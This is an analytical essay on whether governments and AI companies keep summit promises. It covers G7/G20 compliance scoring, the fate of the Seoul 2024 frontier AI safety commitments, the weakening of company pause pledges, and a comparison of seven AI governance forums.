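The longest record of whether governments keep the promises they make at informal summits comes from two research groups at the University of Toronto. The G7 Research Group has published yearly reports since 1996, and the G20 Research Group adapted its method. Analysts list every commitment in the leaders' texts, pick a small number and look for public evidence of what each member did. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or doing the opposite of what it promised. The formula 50 × (*S* + 1) turns an average score *S* into a percentage.

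The latest G7 compliance score is 80%. In the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) based it on 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made in June 2025. The two previous summits scored 92% and 96%. Two of the 20 commitments were about AI, one on helping small firms adopt it and one on using it in energy systems. Both scored 88%, and neither concerned safety.

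Scott, in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, counts a record 70 commitments on digital technology at the 2025 summit. Over the years the group has assessed 22 commitments in this field, and Scott puts average compliance with them at 74%, a little below the 78% for all subjects. (The 74% may be a mistake, because the lowest score she gives for any year is 72% and three years scored above 90%.)

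*2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) found that compliance averaged 70% across the 13 commitments it assessed, out of 174. None of the 13 was about AI. The closest, on the transparency of digital platforms, scored 79%. China scored 77% overall and the United States 27%, the lowest of any member. President Biden had agreed to the Rio text, but Trump was in office for most of the year assessed. The American score therefore reflects elections more than how the G20 works, although elections will also affect whether members of an AI forum keep their commitments.

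A good objection to the method is that the scale gives half marks for starting, so a group that started work on every commitment but completed none would score 50%. The G7's 80% comes from 160 scores (eight members and 20 commitments), of which 106 are full compliance, 45 partial and nine failures. Counting only full compliance would give 66%.

Scores also depend on which commitments are assessed. The G20 analysts prefer ones that they can measure and that members can at least partly meet within a year, which is practical but leaves out slow and difficult promises. Every commitment then counts equally. In the G7 report, a promise to "promote" investment in quantum technology scored 100%. A promise to write a roadmap for critical minerals markets, with a set of minimum criteria, was specific enough that a failure to keep it would be clear, and it came last with 31%.

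Relying on public information favours governments that publicise what they do. The analysts are volunteers, although they invite corrections and will change a score when new evidence appears. The most serious objection is that the score ignores what a government had already planned, so a government that was going to subsidise AI for small firms anyway still gets full marks. The scores are reasonable for comparing members on the same promise, but they don't measure a summit's influence.

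### What became of the Seoul promises

The best-documented promises about AI are those companies made in Seoul in May 2024. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit (Freshfields, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*). The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the sixteen original signatories when the deadline passed on 10 February 2025. It found that most, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not done everything they promised. According to ITU, the group's tracker showed that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

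Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to METR. Ten of those twelve were original signatories, the same number that the tracker had credited with full or partial compliance ten months earlier, so most of the companies that missed the deadline seem never to have caught up. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one. Neither Zhipu (now called Z.ai), one of those three, nor the French company Mistral had done so by June 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

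METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks defined capability thresholds and eight said when the company would halt development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every rival would score 54%, so gaps in scientific knowledge can't explain all of the low scores. The scores cover what the documents promise, and companies may do more or less in practice.

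Companies then weakened some of their promises. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had given doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example in its threshold for models that speed up AI research, and changed the threshold to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also began to allow itself, when deciding whether to release a model, to consider how much risk the model adds to that from models competitors have already released. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes.

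Anthropic made the most prominent change in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the promise to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. It published long explanations, while the other companies stayed silent, according to an updated version of Stelling and colleagues' study. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. METR had credited eight companies, including these four, with conditions for halting development. The institute has campaigned for years for strong action on AI risk, several of its reviewers share its views, and Mistral complained to Axios that the institute's index penalises open models. But anyone can compare the old and new wording of these policies, and Stelling and colleagues independently describe Anthropic's change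 in the same way.

It is debatable whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise, because the wording leaves room for both readings. The text, recorded in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons. Anthropic published its reasons, and xAI apparently did not. But a policy that makes pausing depend on competitors is hard to reconcile with the text's promise to halt.

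There is also little independent evidence on whether companies follow their published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic and Meta have substantially implemented theirs, but this is based on the companies' own survey answers. When *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) appeared, only Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, had promised outside reviews, and Anthropic limited its reviews to whether it follows its procedures.

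The promises may matter most through their effect on legislation. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The EU's code of practice also requires a framework, and Velasco and colleagues write in an Oxford briefing that the code built on the summit commitments. A company that signed in Seoul and did nothing can therefore be legally required to do much the same as it promised.

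### Easy promises and the selection problem

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that a high rate of compliance may only show that states promised what they would have done anyway. They call an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have without it. The selection problem is that governments choose which agreements to sign and tend to choose shallow ones, which makes the compliance record look good.

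A compliance score can rank a promise that changes nothing above one that leads to more testing. Suppose a company would test eight of its ten models before release without any commitment. If it promises to test eight and does, it complies fully but tests no more than it would have anyway. If it promises to test all ten and tests only nine, it breaks its promise but tests one more model than it otherwise would have.

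Downs and his colleagues also argued that deep agreements need stronger enforcement. The more an agreement requires, the more a party gains by cheating while the others comply, so the penalty for cheating has to be larger.

They were criticising *On Compliance* (1993), in which Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments generally intend to keep the agreements they sign. On this view, most failures happen because the wording is ambiguous, a government lacks money or skills, or the change takes longer than expected. Sanctions are expensive and rarely used, so it is better to make each party's performance visible, ask for explanations and help those that are struggling. Scholars call this the managerial school. Its members respond to the selection problem by arguing that a shallow agreement can deepen, because it creates officials, data and habits that make the next promise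 easier to accept.

The ozone treaty offers some support for this. Russia could not stop making the banned chemicals by the 1996 deadline. Other countries paid to close its factories, on condition that it reported its progress and restricted its exports, and production ended in 2000. The case can be read as support for both schools, since the help came with conditions.

The Seoul record fits the argument of Downs and his colleagues better. Most companies kept the easier promise, to publish a document, but several of the leading ones loosened the harder promise to stop, though they may still pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they would support a slowdown, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. Advice and reminders can help a company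 with a vague threshold or no auditor, but they can't assure it that a rival will stop too, so an agreement to pause would need checks and a penalty for cheating.

### Seven forums by the same tests

In the table, a promise is checkable if it names who will act, describes something an outsider can see and sets a deadline. The same promise made by several parties counts once.

| Forum | Did the US and China both join? | Checkable promises | Who checks | What followed within a year |
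|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Yes | 2: another summit and a scientific report | Nobody formally, but both were public | Both happened within seven months; Britain and the US opened testing institutes |
| Seoul, 2024 | The US did; China attended but did not endorse | 2: company frameworks and ministers' proposals on thresholds | Outside groups | Six of 16 companies fully complied; ministers missed their deadline |
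| Paris, 2025 | China did; the US refused to sign | None with a deadline | Nobody | A summit in Delhi, about a year later |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Yes | None in the governments' declaration | Nobody | Too early; preparations for Geneva |
| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | Open to both, but the US opposed it | 2: a yearly session and a yearly scientific report | The General Assembly | Too early; next session set for May 2027 |
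| UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2023 mandate | Yes | 1: elements of an instrument by the 2026 conference | The parties, with campaigners watching | A single draft text; the final report took almost three years |
| US–China channel, 2026 | Yes | 1: a second session in November | Only the two governments | Too early; no public account of the session by early December |

The Seoul row marks participation as partial because China did not endorse the ministers' statement. The count includes only one of the eight company commitments, the duty to publish a framework by the Paris summit. It leaves out the promise to halt because each company judges for itself whether that promise applies. It includes the ministers' proposals on thresholds, although the text called them only an "ambition", because anyone could see in Paris that no proposals had appeared.

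It is harder to say whether Seoul changed behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and the commitments drew on them, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). Those three could keep the promise to publish with little extra work. The other nine published after the first companies had signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all did so in the first ten days of February 2025, just before or on the deadline, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

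A comparison with companies that didn't sign is less clear. The *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies. Five of the seven signatories have published a framework, and neither of the two that never signed, DeepSeek and Alibaba, has done so. But both of those companies are Chinese, as is one of the two signatories without a framework, so the difference may have more to do with national rules than with the summit. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that seventeen Chinese developers also made their own voluntary safety commitments, which may mean that the idea spread from Seoul or that it was already popular. The summit probably got several companies to write down and publish plans that they would otherwise have kept vague or private, but there is much less reason to think that it made any of them hold back a model.

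The United States and China both took part in the autonomous weapons talks. The 2023 mandate counts as one checkable promise because it required the experts to deliver agreed elements in time for the 2026 review conference. The parties themselves judged whether the promise was kept, but campaigners published the drafts, so outsiders could follow what changed. The experts kept the promise, finishing two months before the conference.

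It also illustrates the selection problem. The promise was about the work of diplomats, and no army had to change what it buys or how it fights. The talks did give any treaty a text to start from, and more states are now ready to negotiate on it. These are real gains, but they come before any change in behaviour.

The Seoul summit asked for more than the weapons talks did, and it probably changed more despite a lower rate of compliance. But when ministers failed to produce their thresholds, no official had to report the failure, whereas the weapons experts had a mandate with an expiry date and a conference to report to. A summit is better than a consensus body at getting demanding promises from willing parties, but worse at making someone answer for them later. It can get both advantages by asking a standing body to report on its promises.

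### What so few cases can show

Seven cases are enough to disprove a sweeping claim. The Seoul summit shows that promises outsiders can check don't require a treaty or a permanent staff, and the weapons talks show that a body of 128 states can deliver agreed work under consensus.

They are not enough to show that one format causes better results. Three of the seven are less than a year old. Companies also made voluntary commitments in Delhi, on usage data and multilingual evaluations, but only the Seoul ones were about safety frameworks. The American government also changed between Seoul and Paris, so the format, the kind of promise or the election could each explain why Seoul did better. The count also depends on which promises are included, and leaving out those worded as ambitions would halve Seoul's score.

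Forums could make later comparisons much better by recording what each party was doing before anyone signed. *AI Safety Policies*, from LCFI, a research centre in Cambridge, is one model. In it, 15 researchers scored companies' policies from 0 to 2 on each of 42 practices that the British government had recommended. The organisers of the Geneva summit could pay for a similar exercise in spring 2027 and repeat it a year later, including some companies that don't sign. Comparing signatories with non-signatories would still give imperfect evidence, but far better evidence than a count of signatures.

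### Signs that a forum is failing

The first sign that a forum isn't working is that its agenda gets longer while its promises get fewer or weaker. The G20's Johannesburg summit in November 2025 made 195 commitments, compared with an average of 171, but in most of them members promised to continue what they were already doing, according to the G20 Research Group. The AI summits have moved the same way. The Delhi summit had seven themes, but its declaration contained no checkable promises.

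The second is that nobody reviews earlier promises. Very few of the Johannesburg commitments included any duty to monitor or report. For an AI summit, the quickest test is whether the new declaration mentions what is overdue from the old ones. The Paris statement fails this test because it left out the overdue thresholds.

The third is that the states that matter most send junior officials, or nobody. Rank should be judged against what the host asked for. Switzerland is inviting ministers to Geneva, so it is a good sign if a state sends one and a bad sign if it sends a deputy director. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit, yet *The Substantial Performance of the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit* (Kirton, 2025) gave the meeting a B, the same as the average of the 19 before it. An overall grade can hide the absence of the most powerful member, so a forum should publish attendance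 by rank and country alongside any score.

Each of these can have an innocent explanation, such as an election at home or a host with a new interest. If two appear at the same summit, the next host should limit the agenda to the overdue promises and invite only the governments and companies that made them.
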